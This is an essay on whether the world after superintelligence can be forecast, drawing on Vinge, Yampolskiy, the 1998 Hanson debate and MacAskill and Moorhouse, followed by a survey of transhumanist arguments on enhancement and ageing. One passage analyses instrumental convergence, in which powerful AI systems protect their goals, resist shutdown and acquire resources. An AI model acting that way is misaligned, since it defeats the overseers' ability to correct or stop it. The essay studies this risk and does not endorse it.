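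The AI Futures Project simulates takeoff and adjusts the results by judgement. In August, Brendan Halstead put a random upper limit on each simulated takeoff (two, five or ten years, or none), because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. He also made a quarter of the simulations last at least six months, in case real research involves slow steps that the model omits. The group had recently found one such omission, the retraining that AI systems need before they can benefit from better algorithms. The August update corrected this, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

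## Is the future after superintelligence unpredictable?

A forecaster could correctly predict the year superintelligence arrives and still not know what the world would look like a year later. Vinge thought that nobody could know. He came to this view through writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that the arrival of greater minds would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding.

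Those are two different outcomes, since people who find new models still understand something. Vinge's writing on the subject combines three claims:

- People can't foresee what a mind more intelligent than theirs will do.
- Today's models of society will fail, because they describe a world in which humans produce all the progress.
- Events will move too fast for people to follow, let alone control.

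Any of these could be true without the others. A superintelligence that took a year over each decision might be impossible to predict but easy to keep up with. Computers already trade shares in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to follow, but investors can still estimate what a company is worth. Models can also fail without any superhuman mind, as the 1960 population equation did when richer people began having fewer children.

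Vinge himself didn't keep to the strong version of the claim, that the world after the singularity is completely unknowable. In his 1993 essay, he expected superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to keep using machines of roughly human ability for lesser jobs. If nothing could be known about that world, he would have had no reason to prefer these forecasts to their opposites.

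### Horizons and singularities

People who make the comparison with black holes often confuse the event horizon, which is the outer boundary, with the singularity at the centre. The horizon limits what people outside can observe, but the equations of gravity still work there and for some way inside. Physicists can calculate what a falling clock would read just after crossing the horizon, although nobody outside could ever see it. At the singularity the equations fail for everyone, including a traveller who has fallen in.

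Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which sounds like a horizon, but his claim that "our old models must be discarded" fits a singularity better. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" as the word for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

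A black hole's horizon is a poor comparison for the limit of forecasting. No signals reach us from any future, so forecasters have always had to rely on theory. The horizon also stays where it is as a traveller approaches, whereas the limit of useful forecasting usually moves ahead as time passes. Hardly anyone in 1993 could have described the AI systems of 2026, but someone in 2024 could have sketched them fairly well. If superintelligence took ten years to transform the world, people halfway through would probably forecast the rest better than anyone can now, but if it took a weekend, there would be no time to update forecasts.

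Even a black hole's event horizon hides less than the wall Vinge describes. Astronomers can measure a black hole's mass and spin from outside and calculate how it will pull on a passing star, without knowing how the matter inside is arranged. The best reply to Vinge's claim about smarter minds is similarly that total quantities can remain predictable when the details are unknown.

### Predicting the result without the moves

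Chess illustrates the argument that nobody can foresee a smarter mind's actions. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't always predict its moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, formalised this claim in *Unpredictability of AI*. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is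 by definition more intelligent than any person.

Yampolskiy's proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. It refutes only the assumption that a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. Correctly predicting 95 decisions out of 100 would be consistent with the proof, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it. But a person with a second copy of Deep Blue could learn its move in advance by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Someone else might need a year to work out what the machine decides in a second. Neither exception helps much in practice, because running a copy of a superintelligence means running a superintelligence, and a prediction that arrives a year late is useless. The conclusion is therefore right for the cases that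 matter, even though the proof has gaps.

Yampolskiy connects his result to older ones in computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as ever producing a certain output. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and programmers routinely write them, especially for programs they designed with proof in mind. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them step by step. But Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some of these systems become predictable if you follow only the large-scale pattern.

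Chess ratings show how much anyone can predict without knowing the moves. On the Elo scale, the expected score of a player who leads by *d* points is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 0.91, a lead of 800 gives 0.99, or about 99 points from 100 games, and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. The formula doesn't use the position on the board, so it can't help anyone guess the next move. As the lead grows, the weaker player becomes surer of the result but no better at guessing the moves that will lead to it.

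Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to explain why this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary randomness. On each turn, you give a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you would probably beat RandomBlue and certainly lose to Deep Blue.

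Suppose that on each turn you give a 10 per cent chance to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has calculated further than you. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from your probabilities, will make about four such moves in 40 and has a 1.5 per cent chance of making none. Most of them will be real blunders. A surprising move by RandomBlue is therefore good news for you, but the same move by Deep Blue is bad news, because Deep Blue chose it over the move you thought best.

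In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that the car will arrive at the airport. He can make this prediction without knowing where they started, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

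The reply to Vinge is weakest on the first of those conditions. A kidnapper might drive just as well, so a passenger can't infer the destination from the driver's skill. In chess, the rules define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote that aim into the program. People who don't know a superintelligence's goal could still predict that it will probably achieve it, but not whether the result will be a cure for cancer or a disaster.

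Chess is also a closed world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In noughts and crosses, even the moves can't surprise people, because they already know the best play. A superintelligence with access to laboratories, markets and human conversation would have options that nobody has listed. It might succeed by a method that people wouldn't recognise as promising even if they saw it in advance, just as no tenth-century general could have planned for radar. People can therefore predict more about a system if they limit what it can do.

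### The exchange of 1998

The claim that models of society will break down was examined most closely in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to write comments and received 13. Vinge replied to these before the September debate on the Extropians list began.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He noted that this is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to get, not just scarce at present. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. The claim could still be true, but people who call the future unknowable and also want to steer towards a good outcome are contradicting themselves.

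He then offered predictions of his own, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. A superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, a forecaster could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Because people will create the first superintelligence, it will probably share its creators' values, and it will have the power to arrange the world accordingly. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, work out which world best satisfies each, and expect the future to settle into one of those worlds.

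The last step assumes that creators can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, but treated this as an exception. Much of the later work on AI safety, including his own, considers avoiding such mistakes the central difficulty. If mistakes are common, the list of possible worlds must also include those that satisfy values nobody chose, which makes it too long to be useful.

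Hanson disputed a comparison that Vinge liked to use, in which posthumans are as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that understanding doesn't simply rise with intelligence. Goldfish can't understand people because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, but humans have language and general reasoning, so someone could explain an unfamiliar kind of mind to them, at least in outline. He also pointed out that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a sharp horizon.

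This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it addresses a slightly different question. Hanson showed that people could probably follow an explanation of the later world, whereas a forecaster has to work it out beforehand without one. A bright student can learn in a term what took physicists a century to discover, but would not have discovered it without being taught.

Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the list, suggested that people might be like ants beside the new intelligences and still predict some of their behaviour (Finney, 1998). Ants can predict the parts of human behaviour that are simple enough for them to grasp, and people might do the same with the new intelligences. He thought that arguments from selection and evolution, which Hanson favoured, might support predictions of this kind.

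Vinge conceded that he had only an intuition against Hanson, not a decisive argument, and that he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, a superhuman mind has an enormously complicated interior that sorts and connects information, but the part that makes the final decisions isn't much deeper than a person. Vinge was left with the milder claim he had made on the mailing list, that progress would become harder to understand. Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording.

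Both men ended up thinking that people could know something about the world after superintelligence, but less than they could know about an ordinary future. This milder claim doesn't specify how much less, or about which subjects.

### What could still constrain the future

The laws of physics are the most secure source of predictions. In 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using them to rule out possibilities. For example, the nearest star is more than four light years away, so no machine that leaves Earth at the end of 2030 can reach it before 2035, however clever its designers. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from chemistry, in which even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

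Such predictions depend on people knowing the correct laws of physics. A tenth-century scholar would have called many things impossible that later proved possible, and today's list of impossibilities probably contains mistakes too. The speed-of-light limit is much less likely to be wrong than most, because physicists have tested it so thoroughly. The larger problem is that physics rules out very few of the outcomes people care about, since human extinction, universal prosperity and permanent dictatorship are all physically possible.

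Even a superintelligence would face limits on what it could predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence for the view that a complex environment limits how well anything can predict, and therefore how useful extra intelligence is. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because the errors would return to their original size after about ten doublings. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by only about 40 days.

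Chaos is a better reason to doubt a superintelligence's forecasts than its power, because an agent can often control what it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by correcting each change in temperature as it comes. A superintelligence that couldn't foresee an election or a price two years ahead might still bring about the result it wanted by adjusting its actions along the way.

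Competition supports bolder predictions, even for someone who doesn't understand how the competitors think. If many agents compete for scarce resources, and those with more resources can make more copies of themselves, the kind that grows fastest will eventually dominate. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on art and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years, the first group owns about 99 per cent of their combined resources.

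The prediction fails if the competition ends, though. One agent might defeat the rest, or several might agree to limit their growth and enforce the agreement. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be multiple independent competitors. The argument is also a better guide to the final result than to its date, because a small advantage can take centuries to matter and something else may intervene first. It is probably most useful for the early period, when several companies and governments would still be racing. Vinge applied it to that period when he argued that no ban would hold. He also expected competition to favour dangerous machines over safely restricted ones, because he thought rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able.

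The agents' own aims also constrain what they are likely to do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in more detail in 2012, that very different final goals lead to similar subgoals. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to build hospitals both do better with more energy and chips. Both also fail if somebody switches them off or replaces their goals. So people might expect a powerful system to protect itself and its goals and to acquire resources, even without knowing its final goal. Arbital applies the same reasoning to an abandoned alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

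Yampolskiy's stronger claim, that all sufficiently intelligent agents share these subgoals, goes too far. A system whose only task is to answer one question by Friday gains little from a power station that takes three years to build. A system whose goal is to be switched off won't resist shutdown. One that gives obeying the law as much weight as its project may pass up resources it could easily steal. The argument applies best to agents with ambitious, long-term goals and few scruples about how they reach them. Whether the first superintelligence will be like that depends on how people build and train it, so the prediction is conditional too.

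The prediction is also only general. People can expect a system to seek resources without knowing which ones it will seek or how, and those details are much of what matters in deciding which safeguards to build.

Starting conditions can help forecasters predict the future after superintelligence if those conditions persist. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off and where a slight change at the top can alter everything below in ways that nobody can trace. He believed that people were free to choose the initial conditions and so make some outcomes less harmful, but warned that the right nudge might not be clear. In Bostrom's 1998 picture, by contrast, the creators' values survive every later change and determine where the world ends up. If he is right, a forecaster can learn a great deal from studying the starting conditions.

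A value's chance of surviving depends on how reliably each generation of machines passes it to the next. In Chalmers's example of an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold increase took 49 generations. If a value has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing intact from each generation to the next, it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving all 49. At 99 per cent, the chance of surviving falls to 61 per cent, and at 90 per cent it falls to about 0.5 per cent.

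High reliability may be hard to achieve, because every generation faces the problem people face now. A machine designing a more intelligent successor can't foresee exactly what the successor will do, but has to approve the design anyway. It would need some abstract guarantee, like the airport passenger's confidence in a friend. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, and describes research on it as slowly getting started. Until researchers can estimate the handover rate, starting conditions are more useful for influencing the future than for forecasting it.

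### Planning for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that events will move too fast for people to keep up, based on the speed of research rather than the strangeness of superhuman minds. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold, because each year running a model of given ability becomes ten times cheaper and companies have about 2.5 times as many chips to run it on. If AI matched all human research effort and kept growing at that rate, total research effort would rise about thirteenfold in the following year. The paper concludes that advanced AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten.

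This calculation counts copies of AI systems as researchers and assumes that current trends continue until parity, so the doubts about both assumptions apply to it too. The forecast is for much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, which need slow and expensive experiments.

To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

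If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. Faster technological change is dangerous because things like human thought, elections and court cases don't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of technological change at the normal pace in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They predict a type of situation, in which people with ordinary brains face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They don't try to predict which weapon somebody will invent or which country will lead. Their list includes decisions about new weapons, the use of AI to entrench a dictatorship, ownership of resources in space, and the rights of digital beings, and it explicitly leaves room for technologies nobody has thought of yet. This is planning with a partial prediction horizon, meaning that present methods give useful forecasts about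 some features of the period but not others.

Many people who expect superintelligence think such planning is pointless. On their view, everything depends on whether the first superintelligence shares human aims. If it doesn't, humans lose control permanently, and if it does, it can solve all the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and that some solutions work only in advance. For example, rivals might agree to share power today because none of them knows who will win, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree.

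Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make decisions, starting work on laws for digital beings and outer space, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. Each relies on more foresight than it may seem to. Spreading data centres prevents a concentration of power only if power continues to depend on large data centres. If a new algorithm let a superintelligence run on a few hundred chips, the policy would achieve little. Making it easier for governments to use AI helps if the systems are trustworthy but does harm otherwise. They also recommend improving public understanding of the problem, which seems useful in a wider range of futures but would prevent fewer disasters by itself.

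### Which forecasts anyone could score

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, you take the probability you gave, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecast can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance, your probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but you haven't identified any move as more likely than another.

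This offers a way to measure a prediction horizon. Suppose a group's average score is 0.12 on questions about the next year, 0.20 at three years and 0.25 at eight years, and that about half of the events happen. The group's horizon for that kind of question is about eight years, because beyond that it does no better than a coin flip. If Vinge was right that events will start to move too fast for people to follow, the horizon should shrink as AI improves, perhaps to five years and then to two. Researchers could look for this before superintelligence arrives. Questions about later years take longer to resolve, though, so the measurement would lag behind the change it was meant to detect.

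Forecasts about the later world vary in whether anybody could mark them.

| Forecast | Who could score it |
|---|---|
| A program rated 800 points above its opponent will take at least 95 points from a 100-game match | Anyone, after the match |
| No probe that leaves Earth at the end of 2030 will reach another star before 2035 | Anyone, in 2035 |
| If three rival companies each have a superintelligence, all three will own more chips a year later | Anyone, but only if the condition holds |
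| A superintelligence will seek resources, whatever its final goal | Nobody, until someone defines which systems and which behaviour count |
| Superintelligence will kill everyone by 2040 | Only the survivors, if the forecast is wrong |
| The world of 2100 will be beyond human understanding | Nobody, without an agreed test of understanding |

The fifth row matters for anyone who judges forecasters by their record. People who predict extinction can lose credit when it doesn't happen but can never gain credit if it does, so a long run of failed predictions would look the same whether they were foolish or the world had been lucky. Only their smaller predictions, about the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems in the years before, could earn them credit.

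A scoring rule also works only for questions somebody thought to ask. Nobody in 1925 estimated the chance that half of humanity would have social media accounts a century later. A forecaster who scored perfectly on every question asked that year would still have missed the internet, along with most of what makes 2025 different from 1925. Asking more questions would help only with inventions people could already imagine.

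## Why do transhumanists want to go beyond human biology?

Transhumanists want to overcome biological limits with technology, and most would like to have superhuman minds themselves, even if they can't foresee what such minds would do. Their view doesn't depend on a singularity. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More writes that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism. Believing forecasts of superintelligence doesn't commit someone to wanting it, and a person who doubts them all could still want to live to 200.

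### From Huxley to the Declaration

In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, the biologist Julian Huxley defined the term as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution without being asked. He thought even the most fortunate people lived far below their capacity, and that human life so far had been a "wretched makeshift". He proposed education, attractive towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to limit population growth, but no drugs, implants or genetic changes.

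Max More dropped the first half of that definition. In a 1990 essay in *Extropy* magazine, he called for intelligent life to evolve "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology. He says Huxley's use of the word came to light only years later. According to More, humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, whereas transhumanists also want to change human biology. He regards human nature as one point on an evolutionary path and believes nobody owes it loyalty.

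More's principles for the Extropians, which he first published the same year and often revised, turned this into a philosophy of life. The 2003 version lists perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, an open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Progress in this sense has no final state. More coined the word "extropia" for a goal that keeps receding, as opposed to a perfect, unchanging utopia.

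A more cautious statement came from 22 people, including More and Bostrom. The version of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) that the movement's main organisation adopted in 2009 has eight points. Its main commitments are:

- People may be able to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings and involuntary suffering.
- New technologies could also destroy most or all of what people value, so reducing that risk is urgent.
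- The well-being of every sentient being matters, including animals and any future artificial minds.
- Individuals should have wide choice over techniques such as memory aids, life extension, reproductive technology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

The last point is close to what More in 1993, and later the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, called morphological freedom, the right to change one's body or leave it as it is. Sandberg derived it from rights that most people already accept. If people have a right to live and to pursue happiness, and both depend on their bodies, then they need some right to alter those bodies. Others may not stop them or force them, but don't have to pay for the changes. The freedom to refuse is as important as the freedom to change, so a deaf woman could turn down an implant even if everyone around her considered hearing an improvement.

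The Center for Genetics and Society objects to morphological freedom on the grounds that a person's body isn't only their own. That seems right about changes that children will inherit, but much less so about a hearing aid. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as believing that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. Morphological freedom can't justify that right, because the child hasn't chosen anything, so the belief needs a separate argument.

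### If schooling, why not a pill?

Much of the case for enhancement starts from things people already do. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls his position a conservative extension of traditional values. Societies spend heavily on medicine and education, and individuals drink coffee to stay alert or meditate to feel calmer. A vaccine gives a healthy child new resistance to disease.

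Suppose a safe, cheap drug improved pupils' reasoning as much as a year of good teaching. If the teaching is worthwhile because it improves reasoning, the drug has the same benefit. Anyone who approves of the teaching but not the drug has to explain what is wrong with using a drug.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel agreed that genetic enhancement resembles the relentless coaching ambitious parents already give their children, but in his 2004 essay *The Case Against Perfection* he took this as a reason to worry about the coaching. He argued that both show a drive to master what people should appreciate as a gift. He also feared a loss of solidarity. In his view, successful people help the unlucky partly because they know their own talents came by luck. If parents could choose their children's talents, others would blame them for the results, and the successful would feel they owed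 less to anyone else.

Bostrom replies that he is asking whether a posthuman life could be good, which doesn't depend on what wanting one reveals about a person's character. His answer is fair as far as it goes, since someone who exercises out of vanity still gets healthier. In *Hyperagency and Hope*, More responds less patiently, accusing critics of idolising "natural" limits. Smallpox was as unchosen as musical talent, but few people think humanity should have stayed open to it. Sandel allows medicine because it restores normal human functioning, but his distinction then relies heavily on what is normal being morally important, even though becoming frail at ninety is also normal.

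His point about solidarity is harder to dismiss, because it is a prediction about how people would behave. It could be wrong, because rich countries built public health services over the past century while they were becoming much better at preventing disease.

Everyone should start from gratitude for human nature, according to an essay on the website of The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism. One reader commented that he liked being human but didn't want to die. A person can hold both attitudes, and the disagreement is mostly about which changes to human biology gratitude rules out.

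### The dragon and the case against ageing

Bostrom makes his best-known argument about death in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a giant dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every evening. Armies, poisons and curses all fail, so the kingdom gets used to the dragon. Officials organise the efficient transport of victims, and wise men say that being eaten is natural and gives life meaning. Centuries later, engineers realise that they could build a missile that would pierce the dragon's scales. A respected moralist objects, but a small boy says that the dragon is bad because it ate his grandmother. The missile works, and the king realises that they could have started years earlier.

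The dragon stands for ageing, which by Bostrom's count kills about 100,000 people a day. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who face an evil they can't prevent sensibly make peace with it.
2. They find reasons why it is really a good thing.
3. Those reasons survive after prevention becomes possible, because nobody rechecks them.
4. Scientists may now be able to slow ageing, so people should recheck the reasons for accepting it.

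The moralist in the story uses an argument from Leon Kass, a physician who chaired George W. Bush's bioethics council. Kass had written that the finitude of life is a blessing for everyone, whether or not they know it. He thought people who know their time is short take life more seriously, and that nobody can be brave or noble without something to lose.

The story is unfair to this position in one respect, because the dragon gives the kingdom nothing in return, whereas the deaths of the old make room for the young and eventually remove dictators. About 130 million people are born each year and 60 million die. If ageing causes two-thirds of those deaths, suddenly ending it would make the population grow by about 1.3 per cent a year, roughly the rate around 2000. That would be manageable for a while, but the population would double about every fifty years unless people had fewer children.

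Kass's reasons don't explain why the present lifespan is the right one. If scarcity of time makes life serious, ageing that killed everyone at forty should make it more serious still, but nobody recommends that. People who lived to 150 would still die, so their time would be scarce too.

Whether people say they want longer lives depends partly on how they are asked. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent said they would like to reach 100. But when the same survey asked whether a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress would be worth it to live that long, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that the first question invited people to sound at peace with death. The answers may also differ because the first question left people to imagine what old age would be like, while the second described the habits of someone who stays fit. Better evidence comes from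 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41 per cent wouldn't accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Their relatives and other representatives had expected them to give up much more.

When Kass has no further arguments, he appeals to repugnance. In 1997 he wrote of human cloning that revulsion can express a deep wisdom which people can't fully put into words, though he admitted that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. Bostrom quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark of 1924 that every biological invention at first strikes people as indecent and unnatural. In vitro fertilisation is a good test, because Kass opposed it in the early 1970s and more than ten million children have since been born through it. Disgust may be a good reason to look for harm, but objectors still have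 to find some. Disgust is also a poor objection to life extension, which disgusts far fewer people than cloning does.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) ask why the present level of intelligence should be the right one, just as one can ask about the present lifespan. They begin with evidence that people irrationally favour whatever they already have. In a California study, electricity customers with reliable service and customers with frequent interruptions each chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group picked the one they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent picked the other group's. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single result like this may have a rational explanation, but there are many such results.

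Here is the test for a safe treatment that would raise everybody's intelligence by the equivalent of five IQ points:

1. Someone says that the treatment would do more harm than good. People might get bored more easily, or invent worse weapons.
2. Ask whether it would be good to lower everybody's intelligence by five points instead. Almost everyone says no.
3. The objector is now claiming that average intelligence happens to be at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.
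4. Most values of most quantities aren't optimal, so this would be a coincidence. The objector has to explain it. If no good explanation turns up, the likely cause is a bias towards the status quo.

Evolution sometimes gives a reason to leave a trait as it is. For example, it has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence, because larger brains had drawbacks that matter less today. They needed more food, which was scarce, and made childbirth more dangerous. Evolution also favours having descendants over living well.

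Another defence is that change can be expensive. The United States, for example, keeps its old units of measurement because switching to the better metric ones would cost too much. Objectors can also point to unknown risks, but unknown benefits count too, and cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters. Bostrom and Ord imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The group could not have foreseen benefits such as medicine, music and jokes.

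To account for the disruption that change causes, they add a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence by, say, five points. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that raises it by five, and everyone sensibly takes it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so average intelligence will rise to five points above where it began. If nobody should add more poison to prevent this, then a society five points cleverer is worth having, even after counting the disruption of adjusting to it. The same should be true if there had never been any poison.

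The reversal test seems convincing for small changes, with some limits. Clarke (2020) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents can meet the burden of proof and that the test applies to fewer cases than its inventors suggest. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes. It would be surprising if the best level of intelligence lay within five points above today's average, but much less surprising if it lay somewhere between today's average and a mind a thousand times as capable. The test therefore supports modest enhancement far better than becoming posthuman.

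It also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asked what status Eton and Oxford would have if everyone could go there. That is a good objection to making people taller, since much of the advantage disappears when everybody grows. It fails for resistance to disease, which helps people more if their neighbours have it too. Intelligence has both kinds of benefit, because it helps people compete to come top of the class and also helps them develop medicines that everyone can use.

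If only the rich can afford enhancement, it could widen inequality. Suppose a treatment raises a family's income by 10 per cent in each generation, and only families who are already rich can pay for it. After ten generations, their income relative to other families' would be 2.6 times what it was at the start. Transhumanists usually reply that governments should subsidise such treatments, as they do schools and vaccines. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) includes making the technologies "widely available" in its definition of transhumanism. Subsidies are a better response than a ban, which the rich could avoid by travelling. But many governments still fail to provide good schools for poor children, so subsidies could easily arrive generations after the treatment.

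Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people can regard themselves as the authors of their own lives only if nobody else designed them. A girl whose parents push her towards the violin can argue with them and eventually stop playing. If they chose her genes for musical talent, she can't argue with that decision or undo it, and she never becomes her parents' equal in the way that children normally do. Habermas allowed genetic treatment for serious disease, because parents can assume that the child would agree.

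Defenders of enhancement answer that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a child also can't undo her first language or the effects of a neglectful nursery. A better memory is also useful for almost any life she might choose, so it probably gives her more freedom. These are good replies to the claim that design takes away her choices, but they don't fully answer Habermas, who thought it matters that another person made the decision. Most people do feel differently about a scar from an accident and one that somebody gave them on purpose, but that is because the person who gave it meant harm, while parents who improve a child's memory mean well. Habermas's argument is much stronger against parents who select a talent for one career than against those who choose a generally useful ability.

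### Would it be good to become posthuman?

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above what any human can now reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking (including the appreciation of music and humour), and emotion. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people living today to become posthuman. He leaves aside whether this is possible, what it would cost and what it would do to society.

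One of his arguments relies on the people best placed to judge the value of greater ability. Gifted musicians seem to want further improvement at least as much as people with little talent, and he suspects that fame and money aren't the only reasons. If gains in ability are still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be odd if a gain just beyond that range were worth nothing. He admits that this isn't proof and that much of the evidence is anecdotal.

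Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A traveller climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. Even without exploring, the tribe could reasonably expect to find valuable things there. There are likewise many more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. This is a persuasive argument that good posthuman lives are possible, but a wider range of lives also includes more bad ones. Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and the comparison doesn't help anyone avoid them.

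Even if posthuman lives are good, someone might not survive the change as the same person. A man whose mind gradually turned into Joseph Haydn's would lose his own memories, goals and personality, and it isn't obvious that he would gain anything. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be different if the change is gradual and voluntary, adds abilities without removing old ones, and leaves memories and friendships mostly intact. Walter Glannon argued that a life of 200 years is undesirable because the later self would have no real psychological connection to the earlier one. Bostrom replies that by this standard it would be bad for small children to grow up, since adults remember almost nothing of being two.

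In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a careful case against radical enhancement, though he doesn't object to moderate enhancement. He argues that many things are valuable to people because of the kind of beings they are, so more of an ability isn't always better for them. Legs that could carry a mountaineer up Everest in an hour would help her deliver medicine to someone at the top, but they would ruin the climb if that was what she came for. Agar thinks radical enhancement brings many practical benefits while cutting people off from the experiences and relationships that now matter to them.

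Bostrom's partial reply is that people who learn to enjoy difficult modern music can still like folk songs, and posthumans could find harder mountains to climb. He also accepts that a person's commitments, for example to a spouse who hates the idea, may make the change bad for that person. His best comparison is again growing up. A seven-year-old can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, but would be wrong to refuse adulthood for that reason.

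But children grow into a life that billions of adults have already lived and can recommend, while nobody has been posthuman. Agar's argument therefore seems a good reason to move slowly and keep changes reversible. It is a weaker reason never to go further, because people who had made each small change could report back before anyone made the next.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, was more worried about the people who did not enhance themselves. When *Foreign Policy* asked several writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all humans share an essence, which he had called "Factor X" in an earlier book, and that this essence matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. In his view, people who change themselves into something superior may claim greater rights than everyone else.

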